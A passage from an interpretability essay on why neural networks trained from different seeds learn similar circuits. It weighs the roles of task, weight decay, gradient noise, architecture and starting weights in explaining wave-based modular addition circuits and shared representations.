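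The task alone can't explain circuit size in this experiment, because the same task produced both compact and widely spread circuits. The task might still explain the algorithm. Networks trained with four other rules, including one that used only the sign of each gradient, fitted all the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on new pairs for 15,000 passes, so fitting the training data is not enough to produce the wave algorithm. But these networks never solved the whole task, so they don't show that a network can solve it without waves.

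### Why a family recurs and why one member appears

A preference for small weights can explain why networks use waves for modular addition, but not why a given network uses its particular frequencies, since all frequencies are equivalent when the modulus is prime. The random starting weights can determine which frequencies a network uses, as in He and colleagues' account of competition between frequencies, but they can't explain why every seed ends up with waves.

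Similarly, the statistics of text can explain why language models place the months on a circle, but not which way the circle faces in activation space. In wide networks with the largest margin, explaining the family of solutions leaves little else to explain, because networks trained from different seeds all use every frequency and differ only in the roles of their neurons.

Most of the evidence on circuits supports weak universality, so the main thing to explain is why networks learn circuits from the same family. Strong universality would also require explaining why the same member of that family keeps appearing. Circuit size needs a separate explanation, because in Sager and colleagues' experiments it varied greatly with the learning rule but little with the seed.

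### Which explanations compete

Two explanations compete only if they make different predictions about the same property. Weight decay and gradient noise do so for the geometry of hidden layers in linear networks. Comparing networks trained on the same data from different seeds may not distinguish the two explanations, since either can produce matching hidden layers. Giving two networks differently scaled inputs would, because the hidden layers should still match under gradient noise but differ under weight decay. In ordinary training both act at once, so the geometry may fall between the two predictions.

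Networks with random weights have learned nothing from data, so any similarity between them must come from the architecture, the method used to set their starting weights, or the test inputs. Shared data and architecture can both contribute to the additional agreement that training produces.

Most of the other candidate explanations can be true together. Data and tasks can determine what information a hidden layer must carry, while weight decay or gradient noise favours a certain geometry for it. The architecture can determine whether individual neurons match or only the space they span, and the starting weights can determine which frequencies the network uses. Greater capacity makes a shared solution available but also adds alternatives, so it explains agreement only when combined with a bias that selects among them.
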